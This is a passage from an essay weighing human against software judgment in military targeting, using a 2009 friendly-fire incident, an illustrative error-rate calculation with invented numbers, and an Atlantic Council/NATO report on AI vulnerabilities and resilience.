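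People are also easy to deceive, and Ramos offers his own case as evidence. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two American Rangers were wounded. He admits that software comparing the same reports might have flagged a contradiction. He still wants a person to make the decision, because he thinks computers can't judge intent in close combat. His story supports using software to check people's judgment more than it supports relying on people alone.

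A fair comparison therefore needs an error rate for the human alternative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person errs in 5% of ordinary encounters and 30% of prepared ones. If 20% of encounters are prepared, the person's overall error rate is 10%, compared with the machine's 18.8%. If none are prepared, the person errs 5% of the time and the machine 1%. The two rates are equal when about 6% of encounters are prepared. Below that share, keeping the person in charge would cause more mistakes, some of which would kill people. No armed force has published the figures needed for this calculation for a real weapon, and the enemy partly controls the most important figure, the share of encounters that are prepared.

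*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues more broadly against treating military AI as a special danger. The Atlantic Council, a research institute, produced it with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, using interviews, a workshop and imagined scenarios. They found that AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks. They consider people the most vulnerable element, because people fall for phishing and other tricks, have their own biases, and may lose skills as they hand over more work to AI. In the report's most manageable scenario, good cyber security and a resilient power supply keep the problems under control.

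That argument is persuasive for stolen networks and corrupted data. It fits adversarial policies less well, since passwords and encryption wouldn't have stopped the ones that beat KataGo. A thousand drones with the same recogniser will all make the same mistake, while the thousands of people in a human army make somewhat different ones, so the risk differs from that of ordinary military deception, even though these attacks could be seen as a form of that still older practice.

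The Atlantic Council warns that the consequences of an attack grow as AI becomes critical to operations, that shorter decision times can impair commanders' thinking, and that enemy interference in a complex system may look like an ordinary breakdown. It doesn't conclude that armed forces should simply rely on AI more, and it recommends that NATO keep rehearsed secondary systems for passing information. A crew that has practised working without the main system can switch it off and keep working when something looks wrong.
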